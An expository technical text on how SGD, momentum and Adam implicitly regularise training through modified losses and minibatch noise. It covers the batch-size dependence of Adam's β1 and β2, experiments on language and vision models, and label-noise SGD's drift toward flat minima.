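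Suppose a model has one parameter w and two training examples with losses 1.5(w − 1)² and 0.5(w + 1)². Their gradients are 3(w − 1) and w + 1, and the training loss is lowest at w = 0.5. The variance of the gradient is (w − 2)², which is zero at w = 2, where both gradients equal 3. The noise penalty therefore pulls w toward 2, although the loss is much higher there. With η = 0.1 and one example per batch, the modified loss is lowest at w = 0.533. Shuffled SGD settles around an average of 0.541, because the modified loss leaves out higher powers of η. With η = 0.01, the two values are 0.5037 and 0.5038.

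Here no value of w fits both examples, so the noise penalty moves the minimum. If a model can fit every example perfectly and no example's loss can be negative, every example's gradient is zero at a perfect fit. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to show that the noise vanishes there, contrary to the common assumption that its covariance matches the Hessian. Perfect fits are therefore minima of both the original and the modified loss, and the penalty can influence only which of them training reaches.

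### Momentum

Momentum adds its own corrections because the update includes gradients from earlier points. *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2025) replaces these old gradients with gradients at the current point and adds a term that corrects for the change.

With full batches the calculation is short. After many similar steps, each update has length about η‖g‖/(1 − β), so k steps ago the parameters were near θ + kηg/(1 − β). The gradient there was about g + kηHg/(1 − β). In the update this gradient has weight βᵏ. The weights βᵏ sum to 1/(1 − β), and the products kβᵏ sum to β/(1 − β)², so the update is

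−η/(1 − β) · [g + ηβ/(1 − β)² · Hg].

This is a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η/(1 − β) on the loss L + η·β/(2(1 − β)²)·‖g‖². The old gradients come from steeper points, so momentum penalises steepness. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent*, prove the stronger result that, with full batches and small enough η, momentum is exactly plain gradient descent on some modified loss once its running average has settled into a particular relation to the gradient.

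For shuffled minibatches, Cattaneo and Shigida average the correction over all orderings of the examples. In a long epoch the modified loss is

L + η · β/(2(1 − β)²) · ‖g‖² + η · β/(2(1 − β²)) · tr Σ/b.

They call the two corrections regularisation by memory and regularisation by stochasticity. The noise term arises because a minibatch's gradient stays in the running average after that minibatch has moved the parameters.

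| β | Memory coefficient (× η‖g‖²) | Noise coefficient (× η tr Σ/b) | Batch size at which the terms are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | B_simple/3 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 2.4 | B_simple/19 |
| 0.99 | 4,950 | 25 | B_simple/199 |

The factor of 19 at β = 0.9 is also the factor by which momentum increases the effective batch size, so the two terms are equal when the running average, rather than a single minibatch, contains as much noise as signal.

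The coefficient 2.4 and the 1/4 for plain SGD measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that momentum strengthens the noise penalty about ninefold. The η/4 terms describe the difference between discrete steps and a continuous path. The momentum terms describe the difference between two discrete algorithms, one with memory and one without, so they vanish at β = 0 while the η/4 terms remain. For full batches, it is simple to convert the momentum penalty to one measured relative to a continuous path. The algorithm without memory takes steps with learning rate η/(1 − β), which is 10η at β = 0.9. These steps add a penalty of a quarter of that learning rate times ‖g‖², or 2.5η·‖g‖², for a total of 47.5η·‖g‖².

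### Where the approximation holds

For plain SGD, the derivation assumes that mη is small enough to ignore cubic terms. Real training is usually far outside this range. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) lists common settings in which mη runs from 0.8 to 78 for a DenseNet on CIFAR images and from 4.7 to 470 for ResNet152 on ImageNet. Momentum of 0.9 makes the effective values ten times larger. The relevant quantity is the product of mη and the curvature. In the sharpest directions, the curvature often grows during training to about 1/η, so the product reaches about m, the number of steps in an epoch.

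Beneventano's analysis allows large curvature but still assumes that the parameters move little within an epoch. Under these conditions, the penalty acts mainly along flat directions. In a direction where mη times the curvature is 100, the penalty's weight is about one fiftieth of its weight in flat directions. On average, SGD descends the sharp directions as usual and drifts along the flat ones toward lower gradient variance.

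The penalty also depends on sampling without replacement. If the optimiser draws every minibatch independently from the whole dataset, the average of H_j ĝ_k for two different steps is Hg, and the noise does not affect the average path at this order. In the two-example problem, SGD with independent draws settles around exactly 0.5. Shuffling makes later minibatches slightly unlike earlier ones. The effect on each pair is of order 1/(m − 1), but an epoch has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the total does not vanish in long epochs. The same reasoning suggests one-pass training on independent examples has no such average penalty relative to the population loss. Noise may still matter there through the random spread of individual runs, which the modified loss ignores.

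Smith and colleagues describe a way to keep a single run on the average path. If the second of two epochs uses the same minibatches in reverse order, the terms that depend on the order cancel.

Cattaneo and Shigida's momentum result also guarantees an error of order η² only over a number of steps proportional to 1/η. The correction moves the parameters by about η² per step, so it moves them a distance of order η over that many steps. The guarantee therefore does not cover a long drift along a valley of minima, where the penalty could have its largest effect. For least-squares regression, the full expansion in powers of η converges only if η times the largest curvature is below (1 − √β)². At β = 0.9 this limit is 0.0026, while momentum itself remains stable up to 3.8.

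The averaging also holds the current parameters fixed, although in a real run they depend on the recent minibatches. For example, if the minibatches are independent and every example's loss is quadratic, the average path of SGD with momentum is the same as the path of full-batch momentum, but the averaged correction still contains a noise term. The noise coefficient is therefore better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size.

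### Tests with explicit penalties

If large learning rates help because of this penalty, adding it to the loss should give the same benefit at a small learning rate. Smith and colleagues tested this with a small Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, using batches of 32, no momentum, no batch normalisation and a constant learning rate for 6,400 epochs. They added (μ/4)·‖ĝ‖² to each minibatch loss and varied μ while keeping η at about 0.002. For each setting they took each run's highest test accuracy and averaged the best five of seven runs.

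The penalty clearly raised test accuracy, and its best strength, μ ≈ 0.016, equalled the best learning rate without the penalty. The learning rate with the highest test accuracy was 16 times the one with the highest training accuracy when there was no penalty, but the two were equal when the penalty was added. Different batch sizes also gave similar test accuracy when μ/b was the same, as the theory predicts. These results fit the theory well even though the experiment breaks its assumptions, since mη is about 24 at the best learning rate. The fit was looser for a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, where the best μ was eight times the best learning rate.

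Smith and colleagues also tested the finite-step explanation against one based on the amount of noise. They took n steps of size α on each minibatch before drawing the next. To first order, this is the same as one step of size nα with the same noise, so a theory that depends only on η/b predicts the same test accuracy for equal nα. But the penalty in the modified loss is proportional to α, because many small steps on one minibatch nearly follow a continuous path. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy at the best learning rate fell from 93.5% with n = 1 to 88.8% with n = 16. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy depended on α and hardly at all on nα. These results favour the finite-step explanation, but larger learning rates also bring training closer to instability, where the expansion fails. Smith and colleagues leave open whether oscillations in that range contribute to the benefit.

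Explicit penalties can also be added to large-batch training, to see whether they replace the missing noise. Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, trained ResNet-18 with batches of 128 and of 5,120. They divided each large batch into 40 micro-batches of 128 and penalised one of several quantities, averaged over the micro-batches:

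- the squared length of the micro-batch gradient, which is the quantity in the modified loss of SGD with batches of 128;
- the Fisher trace, which they approximated by the same squared length with labels drawn from the network's own predictions;
- the squared length of the Jacobian, the derivative of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, with equal or random weights on the classes.

The learning rate and penalty strength were tuned separately for each method. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over two or three runs. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

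| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 128 | 92.3 | 71.0 | 39.6 | 93.7 |
| Batch of 5,120 | 90.0 | 66.5 | 27.7 | 90.4 |
| + gradient penalty | 92.0 | 70.2 | 37.8 | 92.8 |
| + Fisher trace penalty | 91.8 | 71.2 | 40.3 | 93.7 |
| + Jacobian penalty, equal weights | 90.4 | 66.0 | 22.9 | 91.8 |
| + Jacobian penalty, random weights | 90.5 | 66.4 | 26.1 | 92.1 |

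The gradient penalty closed between 72% and 85% of the gap between large and small batches, and the Fisher trace penalty closed all of it on three of the four datasets. The Jacobian penalties, which don't weight examples by prediction error, mostly failed, so that weighting seems to matter. The ranking held on CIFAR-100 when Novack and colleagues added momentum, weight decay and a falling learning rate. Accuracy was 67.5% with the large batch alone, 70.6% with the gradient penalty, 72.5% with the Fisher trace penalty and 72.6% with the small batch.

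Varying the micro-batch size helps to show which part of the gradient penalty improves accuracy. With micro-batches of 2,560 instead of 128, the variance part is about 20 times smaller, while the ‖g‖² part stays the same. On CIFAR-100, training with the gradient penalty then reached only 64.2% accuracy, less than training with no penalty. In a VGG11 network without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 76.9% with micro-batches of 100 to 75.1% with 2,500, compared with 73.9% without a penalty and 78.2% with small-batch training. These results support the view that penalising gradient variance helps beyond penalising the length of the full gradient. But on Tiny-ImageNet, training with the Fisher trace penalty still reached 37.7% with the larger micro-batches, ten points above the unpenalised run.

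These runs show that a variance penalty can replace small batches, but not that small batches work through that penalty. Other changes also recovered the lost accuracy in some cases. Novack and colleagues rescaled the large-batch gradient to the length of a micro-batch gradient. With this change, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 92.2% accuracy, almost the small-batch result, even though its gradient lengths during training did not resemble those of small-batch SGD. On CIFAR-100 the same method reached only 68.4%, against 71.2% for small batches. Earlier work had found that adding artificial noise that is negatively correlated from step to step beat small-batch SGD on CIFAR-10, but this gave at most 67.5% on CIFAR-100.

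## How batch size changes Adam's bias toward flat or sharp regions

In SGD, the corrections from finite steps, momentum and minibatch noise all act as penalties on large or noisy gradients. Adam can have the opposite bias. Its running average of gradients biases it toward flatter regions, as momentum does in SGD, but its running average of squared gradients biases it toward sharper ones and has a much larger effect at the usual settings of β1 and β2. Cattaneo and Shigida argue that minibatch noise reverses this bias once the batch size falls below about 2·B_simple. Experiments show that the best β1 and β2 change with batch size, but the explanation is less secure because it relies on approximations that fail for small batches.

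### Full-batch Adam

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, worked out the correction for full batches. The calculation resembles the one for momentum. Write s_j for the sign of g_j. When ε is negligible and the gradient changes slowly, every parameter moves by about η per step, so k steps ago the parameters were near θ + kηs. Component j of the gradient was then about g_j + kηD_j, where

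D_j = Σ_i H_ij s_i

is the derivative of ‖g‖₁ with respect to parameter j. The gradients in Adam's numerator have an average age of β1/(1 − β1) steps, which is 9 at β1 = 0.9. The squared gradients in the denominator have an average age of β2/(1 − β2) steps, which is 999 at β2 = 0.999. The numerator is therefore about

g_j + η · β1/(1 − β1) · D_j,

and the denominator is about

|g_j| + η · β2/(1 − β2) · s_j D_j.

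Dividing one by the other and keeping terms of first order in η gives the update

−η · [g_j + η · (β1/(1 − β1) − β2/(1 − β2)) · D_j] / |g_j|.

Apart from the division by |g_j|, this is a gradient step on a modified loss that contains ‖g‖₁ multiplied by η and the difference in round brackets. For small perturbations, ‖g‖₁ is proportional to ℓ∞ sharpness, so a positive difference penalises ℓ∞ sharpness and a negative one rewards it (anti-regularisation). At the default β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the difference is 9 − 999 = −990. With β2 = 0.95, which is common for language models, it is −10, and when β1 = β2 it is zero. Unlike in SGD, the finite step size adds no further term, because a sign step follows the same straight line as its continuous version until some gradient component changes sign.

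The effect comes from the lag in Adam's denominator. If a parameter's gradient has been falling, its average of squared gradients is still large, so Adam takes shorter steps with that parameter. Cattaneo and colleagues illustrate this with two weights and the loss ½(3/2 − 2θ_1θ_2)², which is zero whenever θ_1θ_2 = 3/4. Sign descent starting at (2.8, 3.5) lowers both weights equally, so they stay 0.7 apart and end near (0.58, 1.28). Because θ_1 is the smaller weight, it shrinks by a larger proportion. The gradient for θ_2 is proportional to θ_1, so it falls by a larger proportion than the gradient for θ_1, and a slow denominator shortens the steps for θ_2 more. The weights therefore end further apart, where ‖g‖₁ is larger at any given loss. In the simulations, raising β2 moved the path toward unequal weights and raising β1 moved it toward equal weights. A higher learning rate strengthened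 whichever tendency the two settings produced.

The anti-regularisation disappears when ε is large relative to the gradient, which can happen late in training, when gradients are small. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum, as it eventually does on separable data, and penalises ‖g‖² whatever β2 is. Cattaneo and colleagues place ε inside the square root, so their value of 10⁻⁸ matters for gradient components of about 10⁻⁴ or smaller.

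They tested the prediction by training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam for at least two to three thousand epochs, well past a near-perfect fit. With β1 fixed at 0.99, raising β2 increased ‖g‖₁ (with a small adjustment for ε) and lowered test accuracy. With β2 fixed at 0.999, raising β1 decreased the same quantity and raised test accuracy. These results were averaged over five and three random seeds respectively, and simple convolutional networks and vision transformers gave similar results. They used only pairs of β1 and β2 that were not too far apart, because a β2 much larger than β1 causes sudden spikes in the loss that no smooth approximation can describe. The default pair may well be too far apart for full-batch training.

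The guarantee behind the calculation is also weak at realistic settings. The corrected path stays within a constant times η² of Adam's path, but the constant grows without limit as ε goes to zero. The proof also assumes that the loss has bounded derivatives, and large-batch training often runs close to instability, where the curvature can be large. Cattaneo and colleagues add that Adam often generalises better than SGD on transformers, which would be surprising if Adam were generally biased toward sharp regions. They suggest that language models may spend much of their training in the small-gradient regime, but consider this explanation incomplete.

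### Adding minibatch noise

Cattaneo and Shigida extend the calculation to minibatches with the method they used for momentum. They replace old gradients with gradients at the current point plus a correction, expand the correction in powers of the noise, keeping terms up to the square, and average it over all orderings of the examples. The calculation assumes that an epoch is long compared with the averaging periods set by β1 and β2.

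The averaged correction for parameter j, multiplied by |g_j|, is the full-batch term plus five noise terms. The coefficients in the table are for β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, and the noise ratio of parameter j in the table is σ_j²/(b·g_j²) = 1/r_j².

| Term | Coefficient | What it multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch | −990 | D_j |
| Noise 1 | 1,494 | D_j times the noise ratio of parameter j |
| Noise 2 | 495 | the sum over all parameters i of the derivative of \|g_i\| with respect to θ_j, times the noise ratio of parameter i |
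| Noise 3 | −499 | the change in parameter j's noise variance when all parameters move along s, divided by b·g_j |
| Noise 4 | −0.01 | the sum over i of the derivative of parameter i's noise variance with respect to θ_j, divided by b·\|g_i\| |
| Noise 5 | −0.2 | a sum involving the covariances between parameter j's noise and that of the others |

Noise term 4 is the closest counterpart of SGD's variance penalty, but it is almost absent from Adam's memory correction and vanishes when β1 = β2. Noise terms 1 and 2 act through the denominator instead. Noise makes the denominator larger, so the old gradients in it matter less and the anti-regularisation weakens.

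Cattaneo and Shigida prove that the coefficients of terms 4 and 5 are at most 0.4% of that of term 1 when β1 = 0.9 and β2 is between 0.9 and 1, and they drop both. They treat term 3 as neutral, for a reason that involves sign agreement. In terms 1 and 2 they replace every parameter's noise ratio by a single number,

λ = B_simple/b · (N − b)/(N − 1),

which is the noise ratio of the whole gradient with the correction for sampling without replacement. What remains is ‖g‖₁ with the coefficient

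C_total = β1/(1 − β1) − β2/(1 − β2) + (C_1 + C_2)·λ,

where C_1 and C_2 are the coefficients of noise terms 1 and 2. A positive C_total means regularisation and a negative one means anti-regularisation.

### The reversal near twice the simple noise scale

With β1 at 0.9, C_total depends on β2 and λ as follows.

| β2 | C_total | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8λ | 0.8 | 4 | 8 |
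| 0.95 | −10 + 28λ | −7 | 4 | 18 |
| 0.99 | −90 + 189λ | −71 | 4 | 99 |
| 0.999 | −990 + 1,989λ | −791 | 5 | 999 |

At λ = 0.1, when the batch is ten times B_simple, raising β2 from 0.9 to 0.999 changes a weak penalty on sharpness into a strong reward for it. At λ = 1, the same change makes the penalty over a hundred times stronger. At λ = 0.5, which for a large dataset means a batch size of 2·B_simple, the choice of β2 makes almost no difference. Cattaneo and Shigida prove that, as β2 increases from 0.9 to 1, C_total rises throughout if λ is at least 0.508 and falls throughout if λ is below 0.494.

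A simpler expression, which is close to C_total when β2 is near 1, makes the thresholds visible:

C_total ≈ β1/(1 − β1) · (1 − λ) − β2/(1 − β2) · (1 − 2λ).

The β2 part changes sign at λ = 0.5 and the β1 part at λ = 1. Raising β1 should therefore favour flatter regions when λ is below 1 and sharper ones when it is above 1. Cattaneo and Shigida prove this for β2 = 0.999 and β1 between 0.9 and 1, except in a narrow band around λ = 1. At λ = 0.1, C_total rises from −791 for β1 = 0.9 to −710 for β1 = 0.99 and +100 for β1 = 0.999. At λ = 10, it falls from about 18,900 to 18,100 and 10,000 for the same values of β1.

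The recommended settings follow from these signs. For batches well below B_simple, the recommendation is a small β1 and a large β2, and the defaults of 0.9 and 0.999 are a reasonable first choice. For batches well above 2·B_simple, it is to set β1 and β2 equal and as high as training allows, for example at 0.999. Equal values remove the full-batch term, and C_total then rises with their common value at any noise level. If β1 starts at 0.99, raising β2 helps throughout the range only when λ is above about 2.7. For λ between 0.5 and 2.7, C_total is lowest at some intermediate β2.

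Kingma and Ba chose the defaults by experiment rather than by any such calculation. They compared how fast a variational autoencoder, a small generative model, trained with two values of β1 and three of β2.

### Where sign agreement enters

Noise term 3 also comes from the denominator, which contains both the squared gradient and the noise variance from earlier points. If a parameter's noise variance has been falling along the path, the denominator is too large for the current point, so that parameter's steps are shorter.

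To argue that the term favours neither flat nor sharp regions, Cattaneo and Shigida rewrite it. Let n_j be the noise in component j of one minibatch gradient, and Ĥ the Hessian of that minibatch's loss. The term equals 2C_3, with C_3 ≈ −499 at the default settings, times the average over minibatches of

(n_j / g_j) · Σ_i s_i Ĥ_ij.

The signs s_i are those of the full-batch gradient. If the minibatch gradient has the same signs, the sum over i is the derivative of ‖ĝ‖₁, the ℓ1 norm of the minibatch gradient. Each minibatch then pushes its own gradient norm up or down, depending on the sign of n_j/g_j. This factor is as likely to be positive as negative, so they conclude that the term has no preferred direction. They assume that the signs usually agree, which they call the gradient-dominated regime.

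The argument is informal, and the paper does not test it. The following analysis uses the paper's own formulas and finds three weaknesses.

Term 3 has a coefficient of −499, as large as term 2's and a third the size of term 1's, and Cattaneo and Shigida keep term 2. Terms 4 and 5 are negligible because their coefficients are small, but term 3 is negligible only if the quantity its coefficient multiplies is close to zero.

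Minibatch and full gradients also often disagree in sign at the small batch sizes where Adam's bias should reverse. If the noise is Gaussian and all components are alike, the signs agree 92% of the time at b = 2·B_simple but only 62% at a tenth of B_simple. Agreement can be lower in real networks, and was between 51% and 58% in five of Tomihari and Sato's six fine-tuning settings. The approximation is therefore good only for large batches, where Adam's bias is the full-batch one anyway.

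Finally, the term would not vanish even with perfect sign agreement. It averages a product whose two factors depend on the same minibatch, so the average can be nonzero even when one factor averages zero. In the earlier model with one parameter w, suppose a large training set contains equally many examples with gradients 3(w − 1) and w + 1. At w = 3 the gradients are 6 and 4, so every example's gradient has the same sign as the full gradient. With one example per batch, the factor n_j/g_j is +0.2 or −0.2 and averages zero. The corresponding second derivatives are 3 and 1, so the average product is (0.2·3 − 0.2·1)/2 = 0.2. Multiplying by 2C_3 gives about −200. Noise terms 1 and 2, which C_total includes, together contribute +159 at the same point, so the neglected term is larger in magnitude and has the opposite sign.

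At w = 1.5, term 3 is about +250, and terms 1 and 2 add another +249. The full gradient, 2w − 1, is positive at both points, so training lowers w at both. As w falls, the noise variance, (w − 2)², shrinks at w = 3 but grows at w = 1.5. Whether term 3 adds to or offsets terms 1 and 2 therefore depends on how the noise changes along the path. This supports Cattaneo and Shigida's view that term 3 has no universal direction, but it can be large and persistent in a given run. If each parameter's noise variance fell in proportion to g_j² during training, for example, term 3 would cancel about half of terms 1 and 2 at the default settings, and the sign of C_total would change at λ = 1 instead of 0.5.

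### What the second-order expansion leaves out

Cattaneo and Shigida acknowledge that keeping only terms up to the square of the noise may be inaccurate for very small batches, and that replacing each parameter's noise ratio by an average discards the differences between parameters. B_simple also depends on the training settings and changes during training. For these reasons they claim only to predict the direction of the effects. They think analysing the higher-order terms is probably infeasible. They also think it would be of little use, because they saw no further change of trend in their small-batch experiments.

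The averaging matters when components differ widely. In the earlier example with component noise scales of 1 and 10,000, a batch of 100 is far on the large-batch side of the threshold, but the weaker component's noise ratio is 100, which is much too large for an expansion that assumes small noise. In a real network, different parameters would cross the threshold at very different batch sizes, so any reversal would be gradual.

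The truncation is a more serious problem, because for β2 close to 1 it is possible to keep the whole denominator and not only the first terms of its expansion. (This calculation, like the checks on term 3, is not in the paper.) Suppose that all parameters have the same noise ratio λ and that the noise variance does not change along the path. Adam's denominator is then steady at about |g_j|·√(1 + λ), and each parameter moves on average by η/√(1 + λ) per step. Repeating the full-batch calculation with these values gives the coefficient

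β1/(1 − β1) · 1/(1 + λ) − β2/(1 − β2) · 1/(1 + λ)².

For small λ, the factors 1/(1 + λ) and 1/(1 + λ)² are approximately 1 − λ and 1 − 2λ. Substituting these approximations gives the simpler expression for C_total and its slope of 1,989 at the default settings. For larger λ, the simpler expression differs greatly from the one with the exact factors.

| λ | C_total at the default settings | Coefficient with the whole denominator |
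|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −791 | −817 |
| 0.5 | +5 | −438 |
| 1 | +999 | −245 |
| 10 | +18,900 | −7 |

The factor 1 − 2λ changes sign at λ = 0.5, but 1/(1 + λ)² is always positive. With the whole denominator, noise weakens Adam's anti-regularisation but does not turn it into regularisation until λ reaches about 110, when the coefficient is tiny. Raising β2 makes the coefficient more negative at every noise level. Letting the noise ratio differ between parameters does not change the sign of the denominator's contribution.

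This leaves changes in the noise variance along the path, which noise term 3 describes. Their effect grows in proportion to λ relative to the rest of the denominator's contribution, so it should dominate for small batches. Any regularising effect of a high β2 for small batches would then have to come from the term that Cattaneo and Shigida set aside as neutral. The predicted reversal at 2·B_simple is therefore better evidence that noise weakens the full-batch bias than that noise reverses it.

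### Experiments with β1 and β2

Cattaneo and Shigida tested their predictions on Transformer-XL, a language model with about 55 million parameters. They trained it on the small WikiText-2 dataset until it overfitted, using Adam without weight decay, and recorded the lowest validation perplexity of each run. With β1 at 0.9, a larger β2 mostly helped at small batch sizes, but this trend gradually reversed as the batch size grew to 4,096. Tuning β2 improved perplexity by up to 13%. With β2 at 0.999, β1 = 0.9 was close to the best choice for small batches but could be far from it for large ones, where values of β1 closer to β2 did better. The figures are averages over three runs per setting, at three learning rates.

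These trends match the advice, and the improvement is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. But the lowest validation perplexity also depends on how well the optimiser reduces the training loss before overfitting begins. The large-batch runs are also far from the conditions of the theory. In Kunstner and colleagues' version of this task, the whole training set is 16,240 sequences. If the batches here count the same sequences, a batch of 4,096 gives only about four steps per epoch, or about 400 steps in 100 epochs. Adam's moving average of squared gradients, with β2 = 0.999, has not settled by then. The average age of the squared gradients in it is about 190 steps rather than 999, according to a formula that Cattaneo and colleagues give for the start of training. The full-batch term therefore has the same sign but is much smaller in magnitude than −990.

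To examine the mechanism directly, Cattaneo and Shigida also measured ℓ∞ sharpness, using gradient ascent to search for the worst perturbation. This captures curvature as well as the first-order term ‖g‖₁. They measured it at epoch 9 for batches of 64 (16 repeated runs) and at epoch 100 for batches of 4,096 (32 repeated runs), near where overfitting typically began. They then correlated sharpness with validation loss. These correlations are relevant to the theory but do not isolate the effect of memory, because runs with different β2 have generally reached different training losses by the same epoch, and sharpness can differ for that reason alone.

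In a larger experiment, they trained a Llama 3 model with about 280 million parameters for one pass over 25 billion tokens of web text, about 90 tokens per parameter. They used AdamW with weight decay of 0.1 and batches of 64 or 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, which gave 96,000 or 6,000 steps. They again measured validation loss and sharpness at the end. Training without repeated data causes little overfitting, so this experiment tests whether β1 and β2 affect sharpness separately from whether sharpness affects the generalisation gap. It is also much closer to ordinary pretraining than training on WikiText-2 is.

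Other researchers have found a similar dependence on batch size without considering sharpness. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They counted the steps needed to reach a target validation loss and tuned β2 for every model and batch size. The table shows the best β2 at β1 = 0.95, with batch sizes in sequences of 512 tokens.

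| Batch size | 85M | 151M | 302M | 604M | 1.2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.9995 | 0.995 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| 16,384 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

For most models the best β2 falls as the batch grows, though not with every increase, and the 151-million-parameter model shows hardly any trend. For that model, lowering β2 further, from 0.95 to 0.9, gave worse results at batch sizes from 1,024 to 8,192. The smallest β2 in the table, 0.95, equals β1, which is consistent with Cattaneo and Shigida's advice to set β1 = β2 for large batches.

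Their advice to raise both values as far as possible has less support. Zhang and colleagues tried β1 at 0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.975. The validation loss at 0.95 was better than at 0.9 by less than 0.02, and 0.975 was no better than 0.9. Momentum made little difference at a batch size of 64 and more at larger sizes. This is consistent with the prediction that a higher β1 is more useful for large batches, but also with the long-known fact that momentum speeds up training when gradients are accurate.

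In these runs, Zhang and colleagues counted the steps needed to reach a given loss in single-pass training, where the generalisation gap is small. The same dependence of β2 on batch size therefore appears even when overfitting is not a concern, and sharpness is not needed to explain it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small batches give sparser gradients, so Adam's denominator needs to average over more steps. Longer runs also needed a higher β2.

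Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, found a simple rule for how long the average should be. They tuned the learning rate, β1 and β2 together for a model with 30 million active parameters, at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences. β1 = 0.9 worked well at every batch size, but small batches needed a much higher β2. The best choice kept the half-life of the squared-gradient average roughly constant in tokens, where the half-life is the amount of data after which a gradient's weight in the average has halved. When the batch size changes from b to b′, the rule changes β2 to

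β2′ = β2^(b′/b).

At β2 = 0.95, Adam's running average of squared gradients has a half-life of 13.5 steps, or about 6,900 sequences with batches of 512. To keep the half-life at 6,900 sequences with one sequence per batch, β2 must be 0.9999.

Marek and colleagues then applied the rule to an earlier experiment by Lechao Xiao, in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256 at a fixed β2 of 0.95. With β2 scaled by the rule and no other tuning, the small batches did as well as the large ones. The rule also improved Adam when training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on single-sequence batches.

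These results suggest a more ordinary reason for raising β2 at small batch sizes. At β2 = 0.95, Adam's denominator averages over only about twenty minibatches. When the minibatches are small, this estimate is noisy, and an unusually large gradient shrinks its own step, as in the earlier example of skewed gradients. Raising β2 so that the average covers a fixed amount of data avoids both problems. Marek and colleagues do not derive this rule, and they leave open why it works.

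The explanations make different predictions. If the best half-life is fixed in tokens, the best β2 changes smoothly with batch size and B_simple has no special role. Cattaneo and Shigida's theory instead implies a change of direction near 2·B_simple, and a best β1 that rises toward β2 for large batches. Marek and colleagues found that β1 = 0.9 was good even at 4,096 sequences, which fits the theory poorly. However, their single-pass runs measured validation loss without the overfitting that the theory is meant to address. A more decisive test would measure B_simple during training, vary β2 at batch sizes above and below it, and compare sharpness at equal training loss.

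## Noise, stability and flat minima

The modified losses for SGD and Adam describe an optimiser's average path while the loss is still falling. Noise can also influence where training ends. It can push the parameters along a connected set of solutions that all fit the training data, toward flatter ones. It can also make the optimiser unstable at sharp minima, so that training settles only at flatter ones. Flatness here means low curvature, as measured by the eigenvalues of the Hessian H. At an exact minimum, the largest eigenvalue S determines the ℓ2 sharpness, which is about ρ²S/2 for a small perturbation budget ρ. The trace, tr H, adds up the curvature in all directions.

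### Drift along a valley of perfect fits

Barrett and Dherin's two-weight model predicts pqx. When the input and target are both 1, the model fits perfectly wherever pq = 1, and these points form a curve along the floor of a valley in the loss. The largest curvature at each point on the curve is S = p² + q², so (1, 1), with curvature 2, is flatter than (2, 0.5), with 4.25. Gradient descent with learning rate η shrinks p² − q² by the fraction η²e² per step, where e is the prediction error. The weights therefore become more equal only while there is error, and they stop wherever the model first fits the target.

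Label-noise SGD keeps the weights moving by adding a fresh random error, +σ or −σ, to the target before each step, so the prediction error is ±σ even at a perfect fit. The noise pushes pq above and below 1 and the gradient pulls it back, while p² − q² shrinks at every step. The weights drift along the valley floor until they have equal magnitude, where the valley is flattest. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, p² − q² halves roughly every 220 to 250 steps.

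Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved a general version for models with squared loss. Label-noise SGD behaves as if it were minimising

L + (ησ²/b) · R, with R = −(1/2η) · Σ_i log(1 − ηh_i/2) = Σ_i (h_i/4 + ηh_i²/16 + …),

where the h_i are the eigenvalues of H. For a small learning rate, R is a quarter of the trace. As ηS approaches 2, the largest eigenvalue dominates, so a large learning rate penalises sharp directions more than the ratio η/b alone would suggest. Momentum multiplies the strength of the penalty by 1/(1 − β), or 10 at β = 0.9.

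The penalty comes from random movement across the valley. Where the valley is narrow, the same movement raises the loss more, and gradient steps then move, on average, partly toward the wider part. For small η, the penalty equals the gradient-variance penalty of shuffled SGD, because label noise at a perfect fit gives the per-sample gradients covariance σ²H. But it doesn't depend on shuffling and also arises with independent draws.

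The theorem requires a smooth model, a learning rate safely below 2 divided by the curvature, and a starting point close to a perfect fit. It guarantees that training comes near an almost stationary point of the regularised loss within a polynomial number of steps. Blanc and colleagues had earlier shown only that label-noise SGD moves away from a sharp solution by a distance too small to change the model's predictions.

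Damian and colleagues tested the escape with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation or weight decay. They flipped labels at random with probability 0.2 and used batches of 256. One starting point was a perfect fit from full-batch gradient descent, with 76% test accuracy. Another was a deliberately bad perfect fit with 48%, made by first training on random labels, as Liu and colleagues had done. Label-noise SGD escaped both. Starting from the first, it matched the accuracy of ordinary minibatch SGD with random initialisation, and starting from the second, it came within one percentage point. The Hessian trace fell as accuracy rose, which fits the theory but can't show that the lower trace caused the higher accuracy, since both changed steadily over the same runs.

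### Why ordinary minibatch noise can stop

Ziyin and colleagues pointed out that ordinary minibatch noise vanishes at a perfect fit. SGD then stays where it is, however sharp or poor the solution, which is consistent with its failure to recover from Liu and colleagues' bad starting point. The starting weights also affect the result in a simpler model. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem*, calculated that in linear regression with twice as many weights as examples, SGD's final test error still includes half of the starting weights' mean squared distance from the true weights.

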